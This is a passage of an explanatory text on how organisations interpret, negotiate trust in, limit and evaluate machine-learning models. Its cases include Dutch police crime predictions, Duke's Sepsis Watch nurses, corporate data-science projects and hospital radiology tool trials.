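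A hospital could test whether tailoring displays to each role helps by randomly giving nurses and physicians either the display designed for their own role or the one designed for the other, then counting correct decisions in each group. If tailoring works, both nurses and physicians should make more correct decisions with their own display.

For now, there is better evidence for fitting an explanation to what its reader can check. New staff may need the most help, since *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites research in which non-experts relied too much on AI because they were less able to judge whether it was right. Murray-Rust and colleagues add that people should be able to act on what they learn. A loan officer who sees that two missed payments raised the rating can ask the applicant about them. If the screen attributes the rating to "variable 37", the officer can only accept the rating, ignore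 it or ask someone what the variable means.

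## What happens when one group interprets outputs for another?

When software can't give people a useful reason for an output, an organisation can ask a colleague to supply one. The Dutch police tried this with a crime-prediction system. The interpreters gained influence with police managers and eventually replaced the system's predictions with their own without telling the managers.

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) analyses the case, and *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) gives a fuller account. Waardenburg followed an intelligence department at a police station in a large Dutch city for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. She observed its work for 565 hours and held 33 interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, police managers and patrol officers.

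### A crime map that managers did not read

Police data scientists built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) in-house, partly to avoid sharing sensitive data with a supplier. CAS divided the country into small squares and predicted each week where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft were most likely. The riskiest squares appeared in colour on a map, darker where the risk was higher. The model was trained on three years of records for each square, with 28 variables about past crime, such as the number of burglaries in the last two weeks, and 19 about the population, such as the average house price.

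Police managers decided where to send patrols and specialist teams, but they never really looked at the CAS map. After a trial in five large cities, evaluators from the Dutch police academy proposed that intelligence officers prepare the predictions for them. Until then, these officers had searched police databases on behalf of colleagues, a low-status back-office job that required no special knowledge of technology or police work. The evaluators wanted them to update predictions after local events such as an arrest, add details such as burglars' usual methods, and find out why CAS predicted a crime.

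The data scientists liked this plan but did not think the officers needed to understand the model. One said the officers didn't have to deal with "any kind of technical stuff" because "they just get the maps". So the officers had to explain predictions to managers without knowing how CAS had produced them.

### From complete lists to edited advice

At first the officers passed along everything. To compile the weekly list, they selected every period of the week from a drop-down menu for each of four types of crime, 168 selections in all, and typed the results into a document. The average list contained about 28 time slots and 56 places. One officer recalled that doing the job well took a day or two.

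The officers were afraid of leaving out a prediction that might come true, and they didn't know what the managers needed. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to use. They also had no idea what was behind the predictions, though one officer assumed that "all police managers probably know".

The officers then asked the data scientists for a tool that would show how CAS had reached each prediction, so that they could find the reasons themselves. One officer would have been content with the three most important variables. The data scientists replied that the reasons for a prediction were not easy to display, and sent a list of all the variables.

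The officers wanted to know why CAS had marked an area because the right response depended on the reason. One officer, called Fred in the study, explained that if the reason was past crimes there, he could suggest more patrols. If it was that wealthy people lived there, the police should instead warn residents to improve their locks.

The officers wondered why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning, so they searched the police records for clues, without help from the developers. People who come home from work to a broken window can say only that the burglary happened between, say, 08:00 and 18:00. The officers concluded that CAS counted such a burglary as happening at 08:00. If every hour was equally likely, there was only a 40% chance that it happened before noon, so the police might have been patrolling too early.

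Officers suggested another way to calculate the times, but the data scientists called theirs the "only scientifically proven method". Another officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in places where cars were not allowed, but the lead data scientist insisted that the place was a parking area. The study doesn't establish who was right, though a visit to the site could have settled the second dispute.

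The officers had more success with the police. They printed out predictions and asked patrol officers about the locks, street lighting and residents in the predicted areas. Managers told the officers to name suspects where they could and otherwise to "give us as little as possible". So they cut about 28 time slots to five and about 56 places to two, and added details such as "outdated locks" or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts.

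The officers needed a shorter list, because no station can watch 56 places, and they could have made one by keeping the darkest squares. Instead they removed predictions that made no sense to them, including burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before. CAS already took recent burglaries into account, so removing those predictions probably gave recent burglaries too much weight, much as the radiologists double counted evidence from the same X-ray.

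### Replacing the predictions

By the third stage, the officers knew the police managers' needs well and had given up on understanding CAS. Their head of department told them that human intelligence was "by definition smarter than algorithmic systems". They had the local IT desk build a tool in Excel for labelling police reports and finding patterns in past crimes. It used no machine learning and made no predictions, but the officers could see how it calculated everything. For burglaries, it used a weighted average of the periods when past break-ins could have happened.

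The officers now identified problems themselves and looked at CAS afterwards, if at all, to see whether its output matched their conclusions. "We don't refer to CAS anymore," one said. They presented their advice on a single slide, without sources. On one slide, they recommended testing drivers for alcohol and drugs at certain places on weekend nights. Managers checked their phones during the presentations and then mostly did what the officers suggested.

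The head of department thought managers only needed a clear recommendation, so it was best to "keep these choices away from police management". The managers therefore didn't know the officers had stopped using CAS, and the data scientists still believed the officers were making its predictions meaningful. At regional and national meetings, intelligence officers from other stations agreed they needed to replace predictions, so the practice probably went beyond this station.

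Waardenburg and colleagues call the officers at this stage "curators", comparing them with art curators, who began as caretakers of private collections and gained influence as art became harder for the public to understand.

### Why managers became more confident

The managers grew more confident while the advice they credited to the system depended on it less and less. One reason is that the advice became easier to use, since a manager can't do much with a list of 56 places but can send a team to two.

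The managers also appear to have assumed that somebody else had done the checking. One said he expected the advice to be valuable because people "knowledgeable about CAS" had thought about it. Tapestry's allocators had also relied on respected colleagues, but those colleagues had helped to develop and test the model, while the intelligence officers had never been able to examine CAS. The managers seem to have mistaken the officers' knowledge of police work for an understanding of CAS.

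Burglaries also fell by 47% in a year, and the station won a national award for the largest reduction. Managers gave the algorithm much of the credit, and then allotted the officers about 20 minutes at the start of regular management meetings.

The award is poor evidence that CAS worked. Waardenburg points out that criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime. The station with the country's largest fall in burglaries is also likely to have had an unusually bad year before, or some luck. Even if the advice helped, the officers had already removed most of CAS's predictions and added information of their own, so the fall doesn't show which part worked.

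The department could have run a fairer test with little effort. CAS kept producing predictions every week, so the department could have saved the model's top two places alongside the officers' two and counted the crimes recorded in each. Patrols might have lowered some of these counts by preventing crimes, but the department could have allowed for this by sending patrols to only some of the places, chosen at random. The officers' choices may well have been better than the model's, but without a comparison neither they nor the managers could know.

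### Could anyone have explained a prediction?

Waardenburg and colleagues attribute much of what happened to the opacity of machine learning, which they say left an "impassable" boundary between the officers and the model. The data scientists said its mathematics was probably "beyond human reasoning". Even they found individual predictions hard to follow in practice, because the dataset was so large and there were so many predictions.

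But CAS used logistic regression, one of the simpler methods in machine learning. It gives each variable a weight and adds up the results:

log(odds of a crime) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇

Each *x* is a fact about the square, such as its number of recent burglaries, and each *b* is the weight the model has learned for it. Suppose a square has had three recent burglaries, compared with an average of 0.2, and the weight for recent burglaries is 0.4. This raises the log odds by 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12, which roughly triples the odds. A data scientist could have done this calculation for all 47 variables and sent the officers the top three. Adding up the contributions of the 28 crime variables and the 19 population variables separately would have nearly answered Fred's question.

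These figures would have been rough. When two variables overlap, as the number of recent burglaries and the time since the last one do, the model can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily. A large contribution from house prices also would not prove that wealth had attracted the burglars. Still, the officers would have learned much more from these figures than from a list of variables. The data scientists worked in another building, met the officers about twice a year and saw no need for them to understand the model. Their distance and attitude probably did at least as much as the mathematics to keep the officers uninformed.

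### Local knowledge and invented reasons

The officers' local knowledge helped them find possible faults in data such as the burglary times, and it helped managers choose a response. For example, if many doors in an area have old locks, it is sensible to warn residents whether or not CAS took the locks into account.

It was much less useful for explaining why CAS had made a prediction. The officers might be right that former prisoners lived near a marked square, but this didn't show that CAS had marked the square for that reason, or that those people had committed any burglaries. A manager reading the two facts together could easily assume both. The data scientists encouraged such guesswork. Their lead developer suggested an officer might add that an area had drug problems, so perhaps addicts were breaking in, and that perhaps the houses had poor locks.

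Invented reasons are most dangerous when they implicate particular people. The police had left data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling, but at the managers' request, the officers added names and photographs of possible suspects by hand. Following up a known burglar can be ordinary police work, but a suspect's name beside a CAS prediction may look like part of it, even though CAS had no data about that person.

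Waardenburg recommends setting clear limits on interpreters' work and monitoring it closely, so that interpreters do not go from translating outputs to replacing them. She also suggests involving developers and users together from the start, which would require developers to learn about police work and the police to learn something about the model.

### Nurses who relayed alerts

Duke's rapid response nurses had a similar job. They had to explain Sepsis Watch to physicians without knowing the reasons for its alerts. Unlike the police officers, they could not replace an output with their own. They had to phone about every black or red card and were not allowed to diagnose or treat sepsis on their own.

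*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) explains that the hospital put nurses between the Sepsis Watch software and the physicians because an earlier alert had failed. That alert had appeared on screen more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. Even with Sepsis Watch, only about 20% of high-risk alerts were correct.

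The nurses began reading a patient's chart before they phoned, to prepare for physicians' questions. The designers had not planned this step. A nurse still couldn't explain why the card was red, but could tell the physician that the patient had a fever and falling blood pressure.

This reason also came from the nurse rather than the model, but it was safer than the police officers' reasons because the physician could check it at the bedside within minutes. Sendak and colleagues argue that only the clinical decision needs an explanation, not the model's output, and that nurses did much of the work of getting from the output to the decision. There is still some risk of counting the same evidence twice, because the model had used much of the same chart.

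Duke also had better ways of correcting its system than the Dutch police did. Two nurses helped to design Sepsis Watch, and staff trained others individually during shifts. After a month, a committee used the nurses' feedback to change how people worked with the system, and a new version of the screen followed a month later. The committee also met every month to discuss individual failures of diagnosis and treatment. At the Dutch police, an officer who thought a prediction was wrong could only email a data scientist, who disagreed.

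Sendak and colleagues are mostly the people who built Sepsis Watch, so they had an interest in its success. However, Madeleine Clare Elish, an independently funded anthropologist, carried out 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The team concluded that clinicians may have trusted the model too much early on and then adjusted, but it didn't measure whether they got better at telling good alerts from bad ones.

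The arrangement was also hard on the nurses. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) calls what the nurses did "repair work", because the system had disturbed their usual relations with physicians and they had to restore them. They asked physicians how they were doing to judge their mood, and timed calls for when a physician would be receptive. According to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, the nurses sometimes saved up several patients for one call to avoid seeming like a constant interruption, and the effort took a toll on their well-being.

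Saving up calls is understandable but risky when a patient may have sepsis. A hospital that relies on nurses to interpret alerts should give them time to do so and enough authority to interrupt a physician. Duke created a full-time post for working with frontline staff on the project, but Elish and Watkins still found that the nurses' work was often hidden and undervalued. The problem persists, and Scientific American more recently described nurses who had to cope with an imperfect AI product after its use became policy.

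### Briefing senior officials

Intelligence analysts combine secret reports with other information and tell ministers and senior officials what it probably means. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied how analysts should do this when some of the evidence comes from AI. Two British intelligence bodies commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers spoke to 30 analysts and other officials, then ran an exercise in January 2024 in which 16 senior officials discussed a threat to an election, using made-up outputs from a plausible machine-learning model.

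These officials were far more demanding than the Dutch police managers. They examined the AI evidence more closely than they would other intelligence, and all were uncomfortable with a model whose results nobody could interpret. They wanted other sources to confirm its results before they took serious action. They trusted AI more for detecting that something had happened than for explaining why, so they were willing to use it as a reason to investigate.

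The exercise itself may have caused some of this caution. The officials knew they were being watched by researchers, who had told them that AI was involved. The police managers got their advice in a routine weekly meeting from colleagues they knew. Officials might become less cautious too once AI evidence is routine.

Hughes and colleagues expect this to happen, and suggest that officials may eventually not need special briefings on AI as they grow more comfortable with it. Comfort is a bad reason to stop the briefings, because the police managers became very comfortable with CAS without learning anything about its accuracy. A better reason would be a record showing that the model's past warnings had usually been right.

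The study makes the analyst responsible for judging the model. The analyst would receive technical information, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and use it to summarise the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. The analyst would then combine these into one rating of statistical confidence, which would help them choose from the standard terms that British intelligence uses to express probability. Most participants thought the final report usually needed to say only that AI had been used.

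Officials have little time, so there is a good case for simplifying outputs for them. One participant thought a report had failed if its reader needed any skill to interpret it. But each simplification removes information. A minister who sees only a single rating can't tell whether the model tends to miss real threats or raise false alarms, which call for different precautions. British officials know this danger from Lord Butler's 2004 review, which, as Hughes and colleagues recount, found that several key judgements before the Iraq war had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them.

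They recommend providing information in layers, so that everyone gets a conclusion they can understand and anyone who wants technical details can ask for them. They also recommend short expert briefings before important decisions and a formal scheme for approving models. But optional detail may not be enough. In the exercise, officials with technical knowledge led the discussion and left others out of parts of it, and one participant who knew little about AI did not feel confident enough to decide. People with little knowledge of AI are the least likely to know what to ask for, so the briefing should tell them the model's main weakness even if they don't ask.

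Asking for confirmation from other sources is also sensible, provided the model has not already used them. But Hughes and colleagues warn that checking could cancel out the time saved by using AI.

### When does interpretation work?

Duke's physicians had three advantages that the police managers lacked. They knew that an alert came from Sepsis Watch, they had their own evidence to compare it with, and nurses could get problems fixed. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show which advantage mattered most, and neither study measured whether interpreters improved decisions. But an organisation could provide all three advantages at modest cost.

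The organisation would also need to decide how selectively interpreters may present a model's output. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* describes research which found that experts undermined their own authority when they showed a model's forecasts directly to laypeople. The forecasts made the future look so certain that people no longer saw a need for expert guidance. Experts who used the forecasts selectively left some of the uncertainty visible and kept their role.

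This is a fair argument for having interpreters, though the experts also had a personal interest in remaining necessary. The Dutch officers were selective too, and they gained a say in management decisions by removing the uncertainty. Decision-makers need to be able to see that somebody has made a selection, and why.

A police briefing could make this clear and still be short:

- **CAS:** high burglary risk near the station on Tuesday from 12:00 to 16:00.
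- **Added by the intelligence department:** six break-ins there since May, four of them through old locks, according to police reports.
- **Not known:** why CAS marked this area.

A manager could read this in ten seconds. Officers who no longer trusted CAS could still recommend something else, but they would have to leave the first line blank, which the manager would notice.

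## How do developers and business staff agree that a model can be trusted?

The Dutch police's data scientists rarely met the people who used their predictions, but in many companies developers present a model to business staff, who can ask questions, demand changes or refuse to use it. These discussions can expose mistakes on both sides, but they can also persuade people to trust the model without anyone learning whether it works.

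*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes how data scientists and business staff at a large US e-commerce and media company discussed whether to trust models. Passi worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, and the study draws on more than 50 interviews with data scientists, managers, business analysts and executives. Some business staff saw Passi as one of the data scientists and softened their criticism, so the disagreements may have been sharper than the study shows.

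People argued about what a performance figure meant, whether results had to match intuition, whether the data was believable, and whether anyone needed to know why a model made a particular decision. The first two disputes dominated a project on departing customers, and the last two dominated a project on car loans.

### Which customers will leave?

One of the company's subsidiaries, which the study calls DeltaTribe, sold online services to businesses such as dental practices and wanted to know which customers were likely to cancel. A data scientist called David built a model from two years of monthly records about customers' subscriptions and settings. His colleague Max used daily records of what customers did on the platform, but the company overwrote these each day. The share of flagged customers who went on to cancel, which the team called "accuracy", was about 20% for David's model and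 about 30% for Max's.

Parth, a business analyst, had expected 80% or 90% and said his expectations were "shattered". The data scientists replied that customers leave for reasons that aren't in any dataset, such as an order from the boss. Their project manager, Daniel, argued that even poor results were better than nothing. But the analysts already had ideas about which customers were at risk, so the fair comparison was with the customers they would have picked themselves.

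Whether 30% is poor also depends on what the company wants from the list. Jasper, DeltaTribe's chief technology officer, gave the example of a month in which staff contacted 2,700 customers and 500 were about to leave. He first wanted to be sure that all 500 were on the list, and would shorten it later. A list of all 2,700 would meet that first requirement, but by the team's measure it would be 19% accurate, worse than either model. A list of 100 customers, 90 of whom were leaving, would be 90% accurate but would miss 410 of the 500.

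The data scientists instead set up their models to avoid flagging customers who were going to stay, and hoped this would serve both of Jasper's aims. But a model that flags fewer people usually misses more of those who leave, which was the mistake Jasper most wanted to avoid.

The team also replaced its yes-or-no labels with a list of customers ranked by their probability of leaving. The list was more useful because staff could start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. Martin, the director of data science, said it was also a way to "deemphasize the 30%".

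The team presented its results with a list of the factors that had counted most, such as whether a customer had enabled email. Martin asked whether the factors matched the analysts' "gut feeling". "Definitely!" said Parth's colleague Charles. "These are things we already focus on." During the hour-long meeting, people mentioned performance figures once, and nobody looked at an individual customer's account.

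Parth asked why a factor that DeltaTribe considered important was missing from the top ten. Daniel suggested that the company might already be handling it so well that it no longer predicted departures. That could be true, but by this reasoning people would trust the model more when it matched their intuition without trusting it less when it didn't. If David's older records covered the factor, the team could have trained a model on them to check whether the factor used to be a stronger predictor.

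The analysts agreed to a pilot to see whether using the results reduced cancellations. That was the right test, though Passi and Jackson don't report how it went. Matching intuition did not always persuade people. In another project, business staff rejected a model because it told them only what they already knew.

### Which borrowers will get a loan?

Another subsidiary, AutoServe, helped people with poor or short credit histories get car loans. It sold their details to lenders and dealers, and wanted to predict which applicants these buyers would accept.

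Max, who also worked on this project, noticed that more than 50,000 applicants earned over $5,000 a month. He suspected errors and wanted to fix them. Martin and the parent company's chief technology officer stopped him. They explained that someone with a good salary might still have debts or a past bankruptcy. Without that conversation, Max might have removed or altered valid data.

Ray, a business analyst, had other doubts about the data. Only about 100,000 of a million records included a credit score, and outside firms supplied it as a range. One firm might put a score of 490 in the range 476–525, while another put it in 451–500. Analysts believed lenders usually accepted people who scored above 500, so the team changed the question to whether an applicant did. Scores in the 476–525 range could fall on either side of 500, and Max eventually deleted those records. Of the applicants his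 model then marked as above 500, 76% were.

This figure is hard to interpret. Deleting the records closest to the cut-off made the test easier, but AutoServe would still receive applicants like these. If 70% of the remaining applicants scored above 500, a model that marked everyone as above 500 would be right 70% of the time. The model also no longer predicted whether a lender would approve the loan, which was what AutoServe had asked about.

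The business team didn't like the model's numbers, but they mainly complained that they couldn't tell how the model worked. Bart, a project manager, said they had received a short note with the numbers and the name of the technique, as if the question were "do you like these numbers?" Max had used a neural network and could not say why it made particular decisions, but he considered this "not that important". Martin proposed a pilot and was willing to call the model a failure if it didn't help. The business team refused, and Max went back to work on the model.

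DeltaTribe agreed to test a model that was right 30% of the time, while AutoServe refused to test one that was right 76% of the time. These percentages measure success at different tasks, but the companies evidently did not base their decisions on them. DeltaTribe's analysts had seen factors they recognised, whereas AutoServe's staff had seen formulas. AutoServe may also have had more to lose. Ray explained that dealers were likely to cancel if they received applicants they couldn't finance. A silent trial like Duke's would have avoided that risk, provided lenders told AutoServe which applicants they had accepted.

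### Re-testing and negotiation

Passi and Jackson distinguish two ways of checking a model. In "algorithmic witnessing", data scientists retrace the technical steps and try to reproduce the results. In "deliberative accountability", people with different expertise discuss the data, the assumptions and what would count as success.

Technical checks and discussion can each find mistakes that the other misses. In tenfold validation, a common technical check, a developer splits the data into ten parts, trains the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until every part has served as the test. This can expose a model that has only memorised its data. It can't expose Max's deletion of the difficult applicants, because they would be missing from all ten parts. A business analyst who heard about the deletion could see the problem without any statistics, but discussion alone wouldn't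 show how often the model was right.

Both methods depend on knowing what the developers did. The company strongly emphasised documenting code, but data scientists' decisions about cleaning data and choosing models were less visible. Staff also used a shortcut, which was to judge work by who produced it. Business teams trusted results from senior analysts and scientists, and data scientists trusted data more when it came from business analysts than from data engineers. A colleague's reputation is some evidence, but staff still need a record of what the colleague did, such as which applicants' records they deleted.

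### When does negotiation improve a model?

Negotiation can change the model, the experts' minds or the way an organisation works. Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, found examples of all three in projects at two Australian public agencies and a US conglomerate.

The conglomerate had to check the safety policies of about 80,000 new contractors a year. Its compliance manager had written the criteria and believed few people were better at applying them. In a blind test of an early model, the manager disputed some of its verdicts until a data scientist pointed to the relevant passage. "I made a mistake," the manager recalled. The finished tool highlighted the passages behind each verdict. Reviewers could override a verdict and leave comments, which the data scientists used to rebuild the model.

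At a state tax office, the project showed that some people under 35 who ignored letters about unpaid tax had probably just not updated their addresses. The office switched to email, and more of them paid on time. At a hospital, developers had assumed that nurses regularly walked around the emergency waiting area looking for signs of sepsis. They learned that the nurses were too busy, which more testing of the model would not have revealed, and had to reconsider how the model would fit into the nurses' work.

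In each case, people could check a claim against something other than their own opinion: the contractor's document, the tax payments or the nurses' actual routine. The DeltaTribe meeting offered no such check, so until the pilot began it could produce only consent. The company could have improved the discussion by agreeing beforehand what would count as failure. For example, it could have required the model's list of 1,000 customers to include more who later left than a list of the same length chosen by the analysts.

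Rinta-Kahila and colleagues spoke to only 11 people, most of whom had helped to build or run the projects, and chose projects whose teams had made concrete efforts to explain their models. Letting experts revise the answers used to score a model after they have seen the model's own answers is also risky. If they defer to the model too easily, its measured accuracy will rise even when it is wrong. A third reviewer who had seen neither answer could settle the disputed cases.

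Developers may also seek trust before they have earned it. To avoid overwhelming clinicians, the hospital's data science lead wanted to introduce unfamiliar factors slowly, until there was "enough trust in the model". This is a sensible way to teach them if they see the model's errors at every stage. Otherwise, they may get used to the model without learning when to doubt it.

### Where collaboration breaks down

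Many disagreements start before a model exists. Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021). About half of the interviewees worked mainly on machine learning. The interviewees' main problems concerned what the product had to do, the data used to train the model, and fitting the model into the rest of the software.

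Developers often said that clients and managers expected too much. One project manager wanted to claim that a model would produce no false positives. The researchers interviewed no clients, who might have said that developers promised too much. Developers also received vague instructions. Some got a dataset and a request to predict something accurately, without learning what the product was for. Hardly any had to meet requirements for fairness or explaining outputs.

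Training data caused the most frequent disputes. One data scientist received a spreadsheet with only 50 rows. The same person wanted to spend a week or two with somebody who understood the data, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it". Ordinary words also caused misunderstandings. For example, "performance" may mean accuracy to a data scientist but speed to a software engineer.

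Often no team took full responsibility for testing. Model developers considered their job finished once they had measured the model's accuracy, and several product teams had no plan for testing the whole system. Some model teams checked results only occasionally and did not share their methods, which made other teams reluctant to use the model. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data from the product in use, so the others would have had little evidence to settle a later argument about whether the model still worked.

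*Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (Stray, Østvold and colleagues, 2026) studied a Norwegian bank and insurer between October 2025 and March 2026. A temporary team there was building a tool to read documents in insurance cases, and a permanent product team would later take over the tool. Software developers considered a task done when data moved through the system. For data scientists, the real assessment began at that point, with questions such as whether 95% was good enough.

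The temporary team worked on the project full time, while one member of the permanent team said they might get to spend 10% of their time on AI. Product managers from the two teams met roughly every other week, but this did not keep the developers informed. In one case, somebody connected an AI component to an application that advisers used daily, and the advisers noticed disruptions before the developers had properly talked to each other. Moving the permanent team to the floor below made no difference, according to one of its members. The study ended before the handover, so it can't show whether the permanent team came to understand the model.

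Both teams at the bank eventually had their own data scientists, which should make everyday questions easier to answer. Go-betweens can also help, if they don't keep the two sides apart as the police interpreters did. At the Australian hospital, the clinical director translated between clinicians and data scientists but often let them talk directly, so that they could manage without a translator. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes domain experts who passed users' needs on to developers and monitored how the system affected work in the field. Monitoring matters because people may not discover what they should have asked for until they use the system.

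### Limiting a model that staff cannot see inside

Staff don't always have to understand a model's reasoning if the organisation strictly limits what the model can do. In *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) call this approach "envelopment", a term from robotics, where factories mark off the area a robot arm can reach so that nobody walks into it. They studied eight projects between 2018 and 2020 at the Danish Business Authority, which registers companies and checks their accounts.

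One of the Authority's models checked whether company documents had been signed. When an outside evaluator gave it a photograph of a wooden toy animal, the model classified the photograph as a signed document. The Authority then added a filter to reject any picture that was not of a document before it reached the model, but the model itself was no better at handling such pictures.

The Authority also had developers and case workers meet regularly to decide when to retrain its models, rather than letting the models update themselves from new cases. The models adapted more slowly as a result, but staff had a chance to notice outdated patterns. One case worker recalled that bakeries had once committed a lot of fraud, but that looking for bakeries no longer made sense because the fraudsters had moved on to flowers and computers.

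Finally, the Authority limited how the outputs were used by leaving decisions to case workers. For some models, case workers could change the score at which a case needed attention. They could also "mute" a model. When they muted one because its results were useless, the developers took it down and retrained it. Case workers could therefore withdraw their consent after a model's launch, whereas AutoServe's staff could refuse a model only before its launch.

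Limits on outputs work best when staff can check the result themselves:

| Model | Output | How staff could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Probability that a document is signed | Look at the document |
| ID verification | Text read from an identity document | Compare it with the picture |
| Sector code | Probable industry of a company | Read the company's description of its work |
| Company registration | Probability of fraud | Investigate the company |

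A case worker can tell a business owner that a form has no signature without knowing anything about neural networks. Fraud is different because, although case workers can investigate the companies that the model flags, they will not necessarily notice the fraudsters it misses. The Authority could estimate how many it misses by investigating a few randomly chosen companies with low scores.

Asatiani and colleagues advise organisations to look hard for an accurate model that people can understand before settling for one they can't. They couldn't study the long-term effects of these limits, and the Authority funded half of one researcher's PhD. Green's objection that people are often poor at catching an algorithm's mistakes also applies to the Authority's reliance on case workers. But the filter for toy animals did not depend on people noticing mistakes, which is a good reason to limit a model's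 inputs as well as ask people to check its outputs.

### What can a written summary pass on?

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it performs poorly. Nahar and colleagues suggest model cards and FactSheets, a similar format, as a starting point for recording what teams expect from a model. Several of their interviewees said that written requirements helped teams understand each other, but the study did not test whether model cards do this. The Dutch clinicians who saw a similar label for medical models found it insufficient on its own.

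The summary AutoServe's business team received failed because it included the numbers and the name of the technique, but not what the model was good for or what Max had left out. The team would have learned from a useful card that the model predicted a credit score above 500 rather than a lender's approval, that Max had removed everyone in the 476–525 range before testing it, and that nobody knew how well it worked for them.

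A case worker at the Danish Business Authority, who described himself as not very technical, said he understood a model much better after helping to train it and seeing its results. He would probably not have learned as much from reading a card. When the Authority's developers handed over a model, they gave a steering committee a working prototype, documentation and an evaluation plan. If the committee approved, outside consultants put the model into service, while case workers remained responsible for evaluating it.

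Documents are still essential because people leave. One organisation in Nahar and colleagues' study lost knowledge about a model, and even the model itself, through staff turnover.

A company can test a model card before relying on it. It could give the card for the loan model to a few employees who did not work on the project, and ask what they would do with the model's verdict on an applicant whose score was probably close to 500. If they would simply accept it, the developers need to rewrite the card.

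## How does an organisation judge a model it has bought?

AutoServe's staff could ask Max which applicants he had deleted, but an organisation that buys a model rarely meets the people who built it and may struggle to check what the vendor says. In a US hospital survey reported by Advisory Board (2025), 80% of respondents said it was difficult to verify vendors' claims about AI without formal governance.

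### What the vendor supplies

Buyers usually receive some mix of the following:

| Evidence | What a buyer can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures | How often the model matched the answers in the test data | Where those answers came from, and whether the buyer's cases are similar |
| Regulatory clearance | That a regulator accepted one version of the model for a stated use | How well that version works on the buyer's cases |
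| References from customers | Whether the software runs smoothly and staff tolerate it | Whether it is right, unless those customers have tested it |
| A demonstration | What the output looks like | How the model handles cases the vendor did not choose |

Most buyers look at the accuracy figures first. They can be honest and still mislead, as one radiology department discovered.

### Five tools that disappointed in trials

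For 11 months in 2019, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 managers in the radiology department of a major US hospital as they assessed AI tools. The managers were physicians, and most still read scans themselves, so they knew far more about the task than most buyers do. They chose five tools with impressive published results:

| Tool | Published AUC | Source of the "correct" answers | After the trial |
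|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.99 | Average of three children's radiologists | Went further |
| Mammogram | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsies | Uncertain |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88, about 0.05 above experts | Biopsies, or a diagnosis a year later | Uncertain |
| Chest X-ray sorting | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 conditions, 0.85 for one | Four radiologists | Went further |
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91, on a similar measure | Outlines by four experts, checked by a specialist | Went further |

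The managers then tried each tool on the hospital's own images and compared its outputs with the judgements of radiologists they had picked. None of the five tools met expectations. When the managers projected the brain tumour tool's outlines on a screen, one complained that it "takes half the scalp with it". Lebovitz and colleagues describe these reactions but give no accuracy figures for the trials, so it is hard to say how far accuracy dropped.

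### Where did the correct answers come from?

Developers train and test a model on labelled answers, which they call the "ground truth". Lebovitz and colleagues concluded that these labels were the main problem. A label records an expert's decision, which the researchers call "know-what". It leaves out "know-how", the practices that make that decision reliable, such as comparing old scans and discussing a difficult case with colleagues.

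In the case of the mammogram tool, a manager discovered that the radiologists in the developers' study had not looked at patients' earlier mammograms. The developers had withheld these images so that the radiologists and the tool would have the same evidence, but the profession regards skipping them in ordinary work as malpractice. Because biopsies supplied the correct answers for this tool, leaving out the earlier images probably damaged the comparison with radiologists more than it damaged the labels. A tool that beats radiologists who lack their usual evidence may not beat them in a clinic.

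Other labels were doubtful because experts disagree. No further test can establish a child's true bone age, and radiologists use several methods to estimate it. One manager admitted, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." When the managers examined one of their own brain tumour labels, they found patchy areas and argued about how they would have drawn it.

This weakens the hospital's trials as well as the published results. If the bone age tool disagreed with the hospital's radiologists, it may have learned a different but equally acceptable method. A buyer could check this by having two radiologists estimate the same X-rays separately. If they typically differ by a year, a tool that differs from them by a year is doing no worse.

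A buyer can check a cancer model against what later happens to patients, but this is slow. In most of the cases in the two breast cancer trials, the managers instead used one radiologist's judgement as the correct answer. One manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result was wrong.

The managers still pursued three tools, because they weighed errors against the current method and the intended use. A radiologist would read every chest X-ray anyway, so the managers could accept some false alarms from a tool that only changed the reading order, provided it didn't miss urgent cases. They considered their existing way of measuring brain tumours "horrible" and thought almost anything would be better. This argument is weak, because a bad measurement that looks precise can do more harm than one everybody distrusts. Neither argument supported the ultrasound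 tool, which took extra time because radiologists had to draw a box around each spot before the tool could classify it.

In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), the same researchers advise managers not to rely on performance reports alone, but to find out what ground truth (the labels treated as correct) the developers used. A buyer can ask the vendor who supplied the labels, what evidence those people had and how often they disagreed. Asking for a model that explains its outputs is no substitute for these questions, because an explanation can't reveal that the labels were poor.

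### Why the same tool can be right less often elsewhere

Even with perfect labels, a buyer needs local data. Suppose a tool catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of people who don't have the condition. Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients:

| | Hospital A: 10% have the condition | Hospital B: 2% have it |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 18 |
| False alerts | 45 | 49 |
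| Share of alerts that are right | 90 of 135, or 67% | 18 of 67, or 27% |

In general, if a proportion *p* of patients have the condition, the share of alerts that are right is:

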